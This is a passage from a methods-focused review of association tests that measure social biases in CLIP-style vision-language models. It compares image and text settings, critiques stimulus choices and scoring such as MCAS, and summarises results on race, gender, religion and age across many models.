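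A term such as "African American" names a group explicitly, but people use such terms selectively. Caption writers probably mention a person's race more often when they consider it unusual or relevant. Consistent with this, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, gave CLIP artificial faces and compared a neutral text like "a photo of a person" with a text that also gave the race. The neutral text was closer to the image for about half of the White faces, 1% of the Black faces and almost none of the Asian faces. The word "white" may therefore represent White people in general poorly, since most captions of White people presumably leave it out.

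Rare names can also distort the results of text tests. A text encoder may split an uncommon name into fragments, and it has few captions from which to learn what the fragments mean together. If one group's names are rarer than the other's, the test may show a difference between the groups that is due to rarity. Ghate and colleagues suspect that older people's names are too infrequent for the models to represent accurately, which they suggest is one reason text and image tests can give conflicting results for age. They did not check the names' frequencies, and they recommend that later studies control for them.

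Outsiders cannot count how often a name occurs in the training data of the original CLIP models, because OpenAI has not released it. In Conceptual 12M, a public dataset of 12 million captioned images, a generic "person" marker replaces people's names. A model trained only on those captions has hardly seen first names, so a score near zero on a name test would be weak evidence that it treats the groups alike. A test with group terms would be more informative for that model.

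### The first association tests on photographs

The image version of the test slightly predates CLIP. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) introduced the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT), which replaces WEAT's words with photographs. Steed and Caliskan applied it to two models that had learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures without using the labels. iGPT learned to predict the next pixel in a 32-by-32-pixel picture, and SimCLRv2 learned to match two distorted copies of the same picture.

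Steed and Caliskan mostly kept the pictures from human tests that already used them. For the other tests, they used the words as search terms. They looked first in CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled images, but it covered only three of the more than 105 words, so nearly all of these pictures came from Google Image Search. They took the first results that showed only the relevant person or object, against a plain background where possible, and excluded cartoons and images with watermarks or other text. They collected about five pictures per word.

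An image search for "pleasantness" returned mostly cartoons and pictures of the word itself. The test therefore used words that people had rated as very pleasant or very unpleasant and as easy to picture. The eleven pleasant words included "baby", "sunset", "money" and "rainbow", and the eleven unpleasant ones included "morgue", "slum", "prison" and "vomit". Each set of words gave 55 pictures.

With these they repeated fifteen tests from research on people. The table gives nine of them, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

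| Targets (*X* / *Y*) | Attributes (*A* / *B*) | Pictures per target group | *d*, iGPT | *d*, SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 | 1.69* |
| Men / women | Career / family | 40 | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| Men / women | Science / liberal arts | 40 | 0.44* | −0.10 |
| Other people / Arab Muslims | Pleasant / unpleasant | 10 | 0.86* | 1.06* |
| Thin / heavy people | Pleasant / unpleasant | 10 | 1.67* | −0.30 |
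| Light / dark skin | Pleasant / unpleasant | 7 | 1.26* | −0.19 |
| White / Black people | Tools / weapons | 6 | 0.86 | 1.38* |
| European / African Americans | Pleasant / unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 | −0.57 |
| Young / old people | Pleasant / unpleasant | 6 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Eight of the fifteen tests gave a significant result in the direction found in humans in at least one model. Across both models, ten of the thirty results had a p-value below 0.05, where chance alone would produce one or two. The models had therefore learned some associations without any labels or captions. Steed and Caliskan attribute this to the models learning which things appear together. For instance, if White people appear more often than Black people in wedding pictures, a model may place White faces closer to other cheerful scenes. They did not test this explanation by changing the training pictures.

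The two models give very different results for weight and skin tone, although they were trained on the same photographs. An association in the embeddings therefore depends on the training method as well as the training pictures. It also depends on which layer of the network the researcher uses. When Steed and Caliskan took iGPT's embeddings from the final layer, which predicts pixels, instead of from the middle, the result for tools and weapons went from 0.86 to −1.64 and the one for flowers and insects from 0.34 to −0.32. For CLIP-style models the choice of layer is easier, since search and classification both use the final embedding in the shared space.

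The final layer of iGPT showed few significant associations, but the model's output still contained harmful stereotypes. Steed and Caliskan gave iGPT ten artificial portraits, cropped below the neck, and had it complete each one eight times. A bikini or low-cut top appeared in 52.5% of the completions for female faces, and a suit or other career clothing appeared in 42.5% of those for male faces.

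Several of the tests used too few pictures to be conclusive. With six pictures per group, *d* has to reach about 0.95 before the one-sided p-value falls below 0.05, so the results for age and for European and African Americans are compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction. Steed and Caliskan later compared 40 pictures of White people with 40 of Black people, using iGPT and the same pleasant and unpleasant pictures, and *d* was 1.16 (p < 0.001). The change from −0.62 came entirely from the choice and number of faces. Ghate and colleagues took their target pictures for race and age from iEAT, so tests of CLIP-style models have probably used some of these small sets too.

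The larger set also allowed comparisons by race and gender together. White men were more strongly associated with pleasantness than Black men (0.88), and the difference between White women and Black men was larger (1.46). Steed and Caliskan had predicted from social psychology that the overall difference between White and Black people would be closer to the difference between White and Black men than to the difference between White and Black women, and they report that it was. They describe the difference between White and Black women as insignificant, yet they list it in their results as 1.51 with a p-value below 0.001. If the listed value is right, the overall difference of 1.16 is about equally far from the men's and the women's, and the results only weakly support the prediction.

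In the flower-and-insect test, which served as the check on the whole method, the attribute pictures overlap with the categories being tested. "Flower" is one of the eleven pleasant words and "roach" is one of the unpleasant ones, so about five of the pleasant pictures show flowers and about five of the unpleasant ones show insects. A model that merely groups flowers with flowers would get a positive score. "Butterfly" is also a pleasant word and should lower the score, though perhaps less strongly. This kind of overlap is easy to miss when every test uses the same attribute pictures.

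To check for false alarms, Steed and Caliskan mixed all the pictures from this test and divided them at random 1,000 times. 10.3% of the random tests were significant at a threshold of 0.1 and 1.2% at 0.01, close to the expected 10% and 1%. This confirms that the p-values work for random groupings. The check cannot reveal a systematic difference between two sets of pictures, such as one set being darker, because mixing the pictures removes any such difference.

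### Results from an untrained network

In *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) used the iEAT images to run 39 tests on eleven models. All the models used the ResNet-50 architecture and learned from ImageNet without labels, so they differed mainly in their training task. Some learned a geometric task, such as predicting how far an image had been rotated. Others grouped images into clusters, and a third kind used contrastive losses, which bring the representations of different versions of the same image closer together.

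Contrastive models tended to show the most associations. At a p-value threshold of 0.01, where 39 tests should produce fewer than one false positive on average, the contrastive models each had 8 to 12 significant results. The rotation model had none, and one of the clustering models had two. A permutation test on five contrastive and five other models gave a p-value of 0.045, so the evidence for this pattern is only suggestive. One exception was a model that learned the relative positions of patches, which had one of the highest counts despite being among the least accurate. Classification accuracy did not explain the differences between models.

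CLIP's loss is also contrastive, but it contrasts images with texts, while these models contrast images with images. A contrastive loss therefore does not by itself imply that CLIP will show strong associations between images. A later section discusses whether distances between two images in CLIP can be interpreted as associations at all.

Sirotkin and colleagues also ran the tests on a ResNet-50 with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about people, and detected 13 social biases. To find out what caused the results, they shuffled the pixels of the target pictures (tools and weapons, for example) into coloured dots but left the attribute pictures (Black and White people in that test) unchanged. Eleven of the 13 associations remained.

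Shuffling an image's pixels preserves only how many there are of each colour and brightness, so these 11 results must come from brightness or colour. Many of the associations in the earliest layers of all the trained models also linked valence with skin tone or weight. Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that the pleasant pictures contain more bright pixels and the unpleasant ones more dark pixels, so that light skin resembles a sunrise and dark skin resembles a morgue in brightness rather than in meaning.

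This shows that the iEAT picture sets differ in ways unrelated to the concepts they represent. It does not prove that brightness causes the associations in the trained models' final embeddings. Training makes a network less dependent on raw pixel values, and the different training methods would hardly produce such different counts if brightness explained everything. Testing an untrained network is a control that takes little compute. If it gives the same result as the trained one, the trained model's score is not good evidence of anything the model has learned.

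### What else is in a photograph

A photograph of a woman inevitably shows details that the word "woman" doesn't specify, such as whether she is smiling or standing in a kitchen. An image encoder may place one group's photographs closer to pleasant stimuli because they contain more smiles or better light. Steed and Caliskan had rules for backgrounds and text, and they collected several pictures per word in case one was odd. Using several pictures reduces the effect of an odd one, but not the effect of a feature that all the pictures of a group share.

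Hausladen and colleagues measured how much such features matter, using an existing set of faces, made by a generative network, in which one feature changes at a time. The set starts from 100 artificial individuals, each in six versions, with a woman and a man for each of three apparent races (Asian, Black and White). Each version then varies in age, smile, lighting or head position, which gives 18,000 pictures. Nine human raters had judged each picture to check that the changes worked as planned.

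This test compared faces with text, so it was a mixed test, but it is useful here because it isolates what the image encoder responds to. The score for each face was its similarity to a text such as "a photo of a friendly person" minus its similarity to the same text without the adjective. The adjectives came from two psychological theories of how people judge one another, and covered warmth, competence and six other dimensions. The model was ViT-B/32, one of the CLIP models that OpenAI released.

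They then compared pairs of pictures that differed in a single respect and recorded how much the score changed. Changing the individual while keeping race, gender and everything else the same changed the score most. Smiling had a larger effect than age, and lighting had about the same effect as age. The ranking depends partly on how much each feature varied in the pictures. A change from a frown to a broad grin is large, for example, and another set of pictures might have a narrower range. Even so, features that most bias tests ignore had effects comparable to those of the features the tests are designed to study.

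Differences between individuals are mostly noise, which averages out as the number of faces grows. With six faces per group, this noise may well determine the result, which fits the large change in Steed and Caliskan's race test. Adding more faces does not remove the effect of a difference in how often two groups smile. Suppose a smile adds 0.02 to a face's association score, and 70% of one group's pictures show a smile compared with 50% of the other's. Smiling then adds 0.004 to the gap between the groups, however many pictures are used.

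Lighting and head position probably distort scores less in tests with text attributes. Hausladen and colleagues found that they raised or lowered a face's similarity to positive and negative adjectives together, with correlations of 0.93 for lighting and 0.79 for head position. An association score subtracts one similarity from the other, so most of the effect should cancel. Smiling made a face more similar to positive adjectives and less similar to negative ones, so subtraction increases its effect. Lighting could matter more in an image-only test, because a bright face may resemble a bright landscape.

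Facial expression also interacts with race and gender. Of the six groups, Black women had the lowest similarity to words for competence among the faces that smiled least, but the highest among the faces that smiled most. A researcher could therefore find that CLIP associates Black women with competence less or more than any other group, depending on the expressions in the photographs.

When Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis on two large collections of real photographs, the groups overlapped much more and the distinctive age pattern for Black women disappeared. They infer that uncontrolled features hide real effects. That is plausible, but the artificial faces could also exaggerate the contrast between groups, because the generator may produce a narrower range of Black women's faces than exists in reality. The artificial faces also differed slightly in brightness between groups.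 The findings come from one CLIP model, and the artificial ​faces varied in age for only one expression, so they can't show how age and smiling combine.

Studio photographs offer a compromise between artificial faces and pictures from the web. The Chicago Face Database, which many psychologists use, contains portraits of real volunteers in matching grey T-shirts against a plain white background, and includes other people's ratings of the faces. Researchers can restrict a test to the neutral expressions. The portraits hold clothing and background constant and remove most of the variation in lighting, but individuals still differ, so a test needs enough faces to average out those differences.

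### Words and pictures rated by people

Researchers need to choose the attributes as carefully as the targets. Ghate and colleagues replaced the older pleasant and unpleasant stimuli with items that people had rated for valence. The words came from the NRC-VAD lexicon, which has human ratings for about 20,000 English words. The pictures came from OASIS (Open Affective Standardized Image Set), which has 900 colour photographs rated by 822 participants. From each source they took the 25 most pleasant and the 25 most unpleasant items, and checked that the two groups were about equally extreme.

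The new stimuli reduced the variance of the effect sizes by about a third in text-only tests, but by only 4.8% across all settings. Ghate and colleagues also report that slightly more results reached a *d* of at least 0.2, which they describe as better alignment with human stereotypes. The lower variance is a reasonable sign that the word lists are less erratic. The closer match with stereotypes is a weaker argument for the new stimuli, because the tests are meant to measure whether models share those stereotypes.

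Ratings ensure that a word or picture is pleasant or unpleasant, but it may still have other content. This is easy to check in the published lists.

| List | Examples | Other content that could affect a test |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant words | "happy", "love", "brotherhood", "sweetie" | "Brotherhood" is a male word |
| Unpleasant words | "nightmare", "cholera", "murderer", "terrorist" | Stereotypes link crime and terrorism to particular groups |
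| Pleasant pictures | Nine lakes, four dogs, two babies, a sunset | Babies are young people; most of the pictures show no people |
| Unpleasant pictures | Four fires, three pictures of dead bodies, two Ku Klux Klan rallies | The rallies are about race; several pictures show injured or dead people |

Some of the lists are also less varied than their length suggests. "Happy", "happily", "happier" and "happiest" are all among the 25 pleasant words, and "murderer", "murderous", "homicide" and "homicidal" are among the unpleasant ones. If a group's names lie close to one of these four words about killing, they will probably lie close to the other three, and the permutation test does not account for this.

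In image-only tests, the pleasant pictures are mainly landscapes and animals, and the unpleasant ones include more human bodies. Photographs of faces may resemble the unpleasant set simply because both contain people. This resemblance would affect all groups, so it should largely cancel in *d*, but it would distort an SC-EAT score for any single group.

The two pictures of Klan rallies are harder to dismiss, because they could affect one racial group more than another, though it isn't obvious which. An encoder that responds to the people visible in the pictures might place White faces nearer to them, while one that has learned from captions about racist violence might place Black faces nearer. The two pictures make up 8% of the 25 in the unpleasant set, so if one group's average similarity to them were higher by 0.10, its average similarity to the whole set would be higher by 0.008. Whether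 that matters depends on the size of the total gap between the groups, which can't be read from *d*. Recalculating *d* without the two pictures would show how much a result for race depends on them.

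## Tests that compare images with text

An image-target test of race compares photographs of people with words, while a text-target test compares names or group terms with pictures. The two tests share no stimuli, so one is not just the reverse of the other. Ghate and colleagues ran five image-target tests and eight text-target tests on each model. The two kinds of test are related algebraically to each other and to tests that use only one encoder.

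### Group directions and attribute directions

CLIP's embeddings have length one, so the cosine similarity of two items is the dot product of their vectors. Averaging a target's dot products with all the *A* attributes gives the same number as a single dot product with the average *A* vector. With bars for average vectors, the association score is therefore

$$s(w, A, B) = w \cdot v, \qquad v = \bar{a} - \bar{b}$$

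Call *v* the attribute direction. In a test of valence, it leads from the average unpleasant item to the average pleasant one. Averaging over the targets in the same way gives the gap between the groups, which is the numerator of *d*:

$$\text{average score in } X - \text{average score in } Y = g \cdot v, \qquad g = \bar{x} - \bar{y}$$

Here *g* is the group direction, which leads from the average *Y* target to the average *X* target.

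A CLIP-style model has two versions of each direction, one from the text encoder and one from the image encoder. Pairing these versions across directions gives four dot products, one for each setting. The table gives an example with invented two-dimensional directions.

| | Text attributes, *v* = (0.2, 0.1) | Image attributes, *v* = (0.2, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Text targets, *g* = (0.1, 0.3)** | 0.05 (text-only) | −0.01 (text-target) |
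| **Image targets, *g* = (0.3, 0.1)** | 0.07 (image-target) | 0.05 (image-only) |

Three of the results favour *X*, and the text-target result slightly favours *Y*. With two or more dimensions, any combination of signs is possible, so the signs of three tests don't determine the sign of the fourth.

Training should make the text and image directions for a concept fairly similar when captions name that concept consistently, as they presumably do for flowers and insects. Captions mention race, religion and pleasantness less reliably. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) reports that text-only and image-only tests on CLIP found different social biases in its text and image embeddings.

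Reversing the roles of targets and attributes within one test has a much milder effect, because it can change the size of *d* but never its sign. Suppose a researcher keeps the photographs of faces and the pleasant and unpleasant words, but treats the words as the targets. The dot product is the same in either order, so the numerator doesn't change. The denominator does, because it now measures the spread among the words instead of the faces.

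*d* does not reflect the absolute size of the scores, so it depends on where the attribute direction points but not on its length. Any component that all the images share, including a constant modality gap, cancels out in the subtraction.

### American identity

Three early studies of mixed tests, from 2022 and 2023, covered models released in 2021 and 2022, so their results are evidence about that generation of models. All three included ViT-B/32, one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models.

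In *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) adapted research by the psychologists Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji, who had found that American participants implicitly equated being American with being White. Wolfe and Caliskan tested CLIP, SLIP, which is also trained to match different views of the same image, and BLIP, which can also write captions and answer questions. The faces, all with neutral expressions, came from the 597 people in the Chicago Face Database, who had described themselves as Asian, Black, Latina/o or White.

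The main test used eight "we" words, such as "us", "ours" and "familiar", and eight "they" words, such as "them", "theirs" and "other". Three other tests each used a single phrase beginning "a photo of someone who". The table gives the results for CLIP. A positive number means that CLIP associated the "we" words or the phrase with White faces, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Text | White / Asian | White / Black | White / Latina/o |
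|---|---|---|---|
| "We" words against "they" words | 0.46* | −0.01 | 0.45* |
| "...is patriotic" | 0.28* | 0.52* | 0.62* |
| "...is an immigrant to America" | −1.19* | −0.22* | −1.41* |
| "...treats people of all races and backgrounds equally" | −1.31* | −1.96* | −0.37* |

The groups in the database differ in size, so Wolfe and Caliskan used the ordinary Cohen's *d* and took their p-values from a t-test. This version of *d* can exceed 2 in magnitude, and one of BLIP's results was −3.10.

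White people were closer to the "we" words than Asian people were in all three models. The paper's abstract describes White people as closer than each of the other groups, but the other comparisons varied by model. CLIP showed no difference between White and Black faces, and in SLIP, Latina/o faces were closer to "we" than White faces were (−0.49). SLIP was trained on only 15 million image-text pairs, compared with CLIP's 400 million, which may explain some of its departures from the pattern.

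The phrase tests are text-target tests because the phrase is the target and the faces are the attributes. The numerator is the dot product of the phrase embedding with the difference between two average face embeddings. Photographs therefore define the groups, and these tests don't measure how CLIP embeds the word "White" or "Asian". A test built from group terms could also be called a text-target test, but it would use a different group direction.

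Each phrase test also depends on one sentence. Since captions probably seldom mention that a person is White, CLIP may place the sentence about equality near Asian and Black faces just because it contains the word "races". A control sentence about someone who treats people of different races unequally would help show whether the association comes from that word or from the idea of equality. The very small p-values don't settle this, because they reflect variation among the faces, not among possible wordings. Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that different prompts would sometimes produce different associations.

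They also showed each portrait to a question-answering version of BLIP and asked, "Is this person an American?" It answered yes for 96.7% of the White people, 68.5% of the Black people, 61.1% of the Latina/o people and 2.8% of the Asian people, although the database's creators had recruited everyone in the United States. When asked which state the person lived in, it answered "China" for 53.2% of the Asian people.

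The answers about nationality came from BLIP, which has its own image encoder, so they are not evidence about CLIP, although *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) attributes them to a model with CLIP as its image encoder. The answers also match BLIP's association scores only loosely. On the "we" and "they" words, BLIP separated White faces most strongly from Latina/o faces (0.65), followed by Asian faces (0.51) and Black faces (0.34), but in its answers, Asian people were by far the least likely to count as American.

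To test CLIP itself, Wolfe and Caliskan used VQGAN-CLIP, an image generator that alters a picture step by step to bring it closer to a text in CLIP's embedding space. They had it alter each portrait toward the text "an American person" and measured the brightness of a patch of forehead. Brightness rose by up to 35% on average for Black people, 20.4% for Latina/o people, 15.7% for White people and 13% for Asian people. They report no comparison with a neutral text such as "a person", so some of the brightening may come from the generator rather than the word "American".

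### Clothing, emotion and professions

In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested eight CLIP models from OpenAI and one trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million image-text pairs. Sexual objectification means treating a person as a body and disregarding their thoughts and feelings. Psychologists have found that people attribute less emotion to women in sexualised pictures, and the researchers looked for the same pattern in the models.

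The photographs show ten White women from the waist up, wearing either a black shirt or a black bra and expressing emotions as instructed. Each woman appears with two hairstyles, which gives 20 photographs for each combination of clothing and expression. The attributes were texts such as "angry person" and "angry woman", compared with the same texts without "angry". Each set had 30 texts, made by putting six nouns into five templates.

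This design controls the stimuli unusually well. The two groups of photographs show the same women with the same intended expression. The two lists of texts differ by a single word, so the attribute direction consists mostly of what the word "angry" adds to a text.

Another set of tests compared pictures of women and men in three professions, with 20 pictures per gender from Google Images. The attributes were sexual descriptions, such as "person to kiss", and descriptions of the profession, such as "scientist". The emotion tests in the table use the photographs with the more visible expressions.

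| Image targets (*X* / *Y*) | Text attributes (*A* / *B*) | Range of *d* in nine models | Models with a significant positive *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothed / partially clothed women | Angry / no emotion | 0.26 to 1.37 | 7 |
| Clothed / partially clothed women | Sad / no emotion | −0.06 to 1.61 | 5 |
| Clothed / partially clothed women | Happy / no emotion | −1.08 to 1.26 | 2 |
| Female / male scientists | Sexual / scientific descriptions | −0.07 to 0.65 | 3 |
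| Female / male doctors | Sexual / medical descriptions | 0.18 to 1.11 | 7 |
| Female / male chief executives | Sexual / business descriptions | 0.32 to 1.20 | 8 |

The results are fairly consistent for anger but not for happiness, where one model had a significant effect in the opposite direction. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that happiness may be the default emotion in web pictures, or that "happy" near a partially clothed woman may describe the viewer's pleasure. They offered both explanations after seeing the results and did not test them.

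It's also unclear how much the results for anger depend on sexualisation. A bra is a conspicuous object that a caption would probably mention, and any conspicuous object might draw an embedding away from words about expression. Photographs of the same women in an unusual hat would be a useful control. The database contains no men, so the study can't show whether men's clothing has the same effect.

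The identity makes the results for professions ambiguous. The attribute direction is the difference between sexual and professional descriptions, so *d* can be positive because women are closer to the sexual descriptions or because men are closer to the professional ones. Either would be a stereotype, though the paper emphasizes the association of women with sex. Reporting the average similarity for each pairing, as in the multilevel test described earlier, would show which association explains the result.

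Wolfe and colleagues also generated 1,000 captions for each photograph of the women, using a system based on ViT-B/32. Words for the intended emotion appeared less than half as often when the women were partially clothed. The difference was this large even for happiness, for which ViT-B/32's effect sizes (*d*) were small, at 0.22 and 0.19.

### Religion, nationality, disability and sexual orientation

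Most early work on bias in CLIP concerned race and gender. In *Multi-Modal Bias*, Janghorbani and de Melo (2023) built the MMBias dataset to cover other groups, with 250 Flickr pictures and 20 phrases for each group. They searched with 10 to 12 keywords per group, and people then removed irrelevant pictures.

They ran CLIP's ViT-B/32 in every setting except the text-target one. The table gives some of their results. A positive number means the first group listed is closer to the positive words or pictures.

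| Groups compared | Image-target | Text-only | Image-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian / Muslim | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| Christian / Jewish | 1.69 | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| Buddhist / Jewish | 1.61 | 0.31 | 1.28 |
| American / Arab | 1.28 | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| American / Mexican | 1.13 | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| American / Chinese | 0.89 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| No disability / mental disability | 1.48 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| No disability / physical disability | 1.25 | 1.03 | 1.35 |
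| Heterosexual / LGBTQ | 1.67 | 0.93 | 1.46 |

Many of these effects are close to the maximum of 2. Across the 15 comparisons with results in all three settings, the image-target result differs on average by 0.27 from the image-only result and by 0.55 from the text-only result. The identity suggests that the image-only results are closer because the image-target and image-only tests use the same photographs of the groups, and therefore the same group direction, while the text-only test shares only the kind of attribute with the image-target test. For this model and these stimuli, how the groups were represented seems to have mattered more than how pleasantness was represented.

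Janghorbani and de Melo attribute some of the differences to the smaller number of phrases. Using fewer stimuli makes *d* less precise, but that alone wouldn't bring the image-target results closer to the image-only ones.

The large effects don't necessarily measure attitudes to people. An image search for a religion probably returns buildings, clothing, ceremonies and news events as well as faces, and CLIP embeds all of it. Some of the words are also descriptive as well as positive or negative. Janghorbani and de Melo also had CLIP pick the closest words for each group from lists of 60 positive and 60 negative words. The closest word for physical disability was "paralyzed", which is on the negative list but also literally describes some of the people likely to be in such pictures. The closest words for Christianity included "saint", "saintly" and "blessing", which are positive but have religious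 meanings.

The same lists probably produced the effect sizes, and if so, part of the advantage for Christian pictures comes from vocabulary. Other close matches are much harder to excuse. "Terrorist" was the second-closest word to the pictures for Islam and the closest to those for Arabs, and "undocumented" was the closest to those for Mexicans. CLIP is very unlikely to have matched these labels to anything visible in ordinary pictures of the groups, so the matches probably reflect the captions it learned from.

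### Adding the four scores together

Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Multimodal Composite Association Score*, combine the four settings into one number, MCAS, to measure gender bias in image generators. They tested DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Each generator made 20 pictures for each of 28 prompts, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, such as "an image of an engineer". It also made 128 pictures of men, women, boys and girls. CLIP then embedded the pictures, the prompts and a list of gendered words such as "he" and "mother".

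Mandal and colleagues use gender as the attribute, with men as *A* and women as *B*, and the occupation or activity as the target. For each prompt, they average the association scores in each of the four settings and add the averages. A positive total means an association with men. They do not use a second group of targets or divide by a standard deviation.

The identity reduces this sum to a single dot product:

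$$\text{MCAS} = (\bar{w}_{\text{image}} + \bar{w}_{\text{text}}) \cdot (v_{\text{image}} + v_{\text{text}})$$

The first bracket adds the average generated picture to the average prompt, and the second adds the two gender directions. Multiplying out the brackets gives the four scores, which may not have equal weight. If generated pictures of men and women lie further apart than the words for them, the image direction is longer and contributes more to the total. An effect size would remove that difference in length, but MCAS keeps it.

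*Generated Bias*, a follow-up by Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), reports enough to estimate the parts of MCAS. For each prompt, it lists MCAS, "diffusion bias" and "bias amplification". Diffusion bias is the difference in absolute size between the image-only and text-only scores. Bias amplification is the absolute size of the average mixed score divided by that of the text-only score. If all four scores have the same sign, these three numbers determine the parts, apart from rounding. The table gives estimates for three of the DALL-E 2 prompts.

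| Prompt | MCAS | Image-only | Both mixed scores together | Text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Beautician | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.001 |
| Gymnast | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.01 | About 0 |

All four settings contribute about equally to the total score, MCAS, for farmers. For beauticians and gymnasts, the image-only score dominates and the text-only score hardly matters. A reader who sees only MCAS can't tell which settings contributed most for a given prompt.

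The near-zero text scores also explain why some of the bias amplification figures in the follow-up are so high. Amplification is 16.77 for beauticians and 26.06 for gymnasts, and it averages 10.0 for DALL-E 2's female-dominated prompts, compared with 1.47 for the male-dominated ones. Mandal and colleagues conclude that the generators amplify bias more in the female-dominated categories, but dividing by a text score close to zero gives a large ratio even when the numerator is modest. The absolute differences between the scores are more informative, and they are at most about 0.1.

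An MCAS of zero is also hard to interpret without a comparison group. DALL-E 2's average was 0.0515 for male-typed prompts and −0.0733 for female-typed ones, from which Mandal and colleagues infer that bias is stronger when it concerns women. But adding 0.011 to every score would make the two averages equal in size. If generated pictures of any kind of person tend to lie slightly closer to the pictures of women, that alone could produce the asymmetry. Subtracting the score for a neutral prompt such as "an image of a person" would be a simple correction.

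The same study suggests that Stable Diffusion may be more biased than DALL-E 2. It reports an average of −0.98 for Stable Diffusion's female-typed occupations, but this is almost certainly a misprint for −0.098, because the average for all occupations is only −0.02. With that correction, the gap between male-typed and female-typed prompts is about 0.12 for both generators.

### CLIP as the measuring instrument

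Mandal and colleagues argue in the follow-up that CLIP adds no outside bias to the measurement, because both generators already use it. This is only partly convincing, because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to interpret the prompt, while the scores for its pictures depend on CLIP's image encoder. Even if a generator contained all of CLIP, a score for its output would still reflect both the generator's behaviour and CLIP's own associations.

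Suppose a generator draws ten female and ten male nurses. If CLIP places hospital uniforms closer to women than to men, the image-only score will be negative even though the pictures are evenly split. The score can also understate bias, because a stereotyped detail that barely affects CLIP's embeddings will barely affect the score. Counting the apparent men and women in the 20 pictures would be a more direct check. Computing the same score on ordinary photographs of equal numbers of male and female nurses would show how much of it comes from CLIP.

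Image-based scores from two generators are also hard to compare, because each generator's scores are measured against its own pictures of men and women. A generator that draws the sexes as more distinct from each other has a longer gender direction, which raises all its image-based scores, including those for farmers and nurses.

*Multimodal Bias* (Mandal, Little and Leavy, 2023) audits CLIP with 1,260 pictures of men and women, collected through searches in nine world regions. CLIP assigned the pictures labels from a list of 100 occupations and 308 personality adjectives. The researchers then used CLIP's text encoder to compare the most frequent labels with gendered words. The pictures influence only the choice of labels, so the association test is text-only.

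For pictures of women from Arabic-language searches, "feminine" was the second most common adjective. It is close to "woman" because of its meaning, so it would raise the score without any stereotype about women's character. Such a test would be more informative without words that refer to gender by definition.

### Models that fuse a picture with a text

CLIP embeds a picture independently of the text it is later compared with. Fusion encoders take a picture and a text together and produce a joint embedding of the pair, so the embedding of the word "woman" changes with the picture. There are no separate text and image directions, so the four settings do not apply.

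Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings*, adapted the word and sentence tests to such models. "Grounded" means that a picture accompanies the words. They added 10,228 images to the standard word lists and used their test, Grounded-WEAT, to answer three questions:

1. Do the joint embeddings contain social biases?
2. Does a picture that contradicts a stereotype reduce the bias?
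3. How much of the bias comes from language and how much from vision?

To answer the second question, the experimenter keeps the words the same and changes the picture, for example by pairing a word about careers with a picture of a woman at work. If the model relies on what the picture shows, the stereotyped association should weaken.

Ross and colleagues found that the joint embeddings contained biases that came largely from language, and that pictures generally did not reduce them. According to *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023), the experiments used ViLBERT and VisualBERT, and the biases were about as strong as those May and colleagues had found in text encoders, or stronger. *Worst of Both Worlds* (2021) instead measures how a model's predictions for a missing word change with the picture and the surrounding text. The result was similar, with models often following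 a stereotype even when the picture contradicted it.

These results don't imply that language dominates in CLIP. In a fusion encoder, the words and the picture both influence the same vector, so one can outweigh the other, but in CLIP, text can't alter a picture's embedding. The MMBias results also give no sign that language dominates in CLIP, since their image-target scores were closer to the image-only scores than to the text-only ones.

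Janghorbani and de Melo included two fusion models, ALBEF and ViLT, and replaced cosine similarity with the model's estimated probability that a picture and a word match. The difference in favour of Christian over Muslim pictures was 0.37 for ALBEF and 0.45 for ViLT. For American over Arab pictures it was only 0.11 and −0.03, whereas CLIP had a *d* of 1.28. Differences in probability are on another scale from *d*, so these numbers can't show which model is more biased. ALBEF creates separate image and text embeddings before it fuses them, so running the four ordinary tests on those embeddings and the matching test on the fused ones would show how much fusion changes the associations.

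## What the tests find in each setting

Most early studies covered a few models and each study used its own stimuli, so their results are hard to compare. Ghate and colleagues ran the same tests on 131 CLIP-style models in all four settings. On average, the models associate flowers with pleasantness more strongly than insects, whether the test uses words, photographs or both. They associate older people with pleasantness less strongly than younger people when the test uses names, but more strongly when it uses photographs.

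### One set of tests on 131 models

The models are the original nine from OpenAI, another 29 that other researchers trained on parts of LAION-5B (a public dataset of about five billion image-text pairs), and 93 more from the open-source collection OpenCLIP. The smallest has 102 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the largest has 5 billion. The collection dates from August 2024, so the results do not cover newer models. Some models appeared in two of the sources, and the researchers found most of these duplicates by looking for identical effect sizes.

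All 26 tests compare two groups on pleasantness. Five are image-only, eight text-only, five image-target and eight text-target. More tests have text targets because race and gender each have several word lists but only one set of images. Running them on 131 models gives 3,406 results.

The table shows whether the average *d* was positive or negative in each setting, with the number of tests in brackets. The group expected to be more strongly associated with pleasantness is listed first. The last column gives the average and standard deviation for each category as a whole, because Ghate and colleagues don't report exact averages for the individual settings.

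| Targets (*X* / *Y*) | Text-only | Text-target | Image-only | Image-target | *d* over all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | + (1) | + (1) | + (1) | + (1) | 1.34 ± 0.45 |
| Instruments / weapons | + (1) | + (1) | + (1) | + (1) | 1.49 ± 0.39 |
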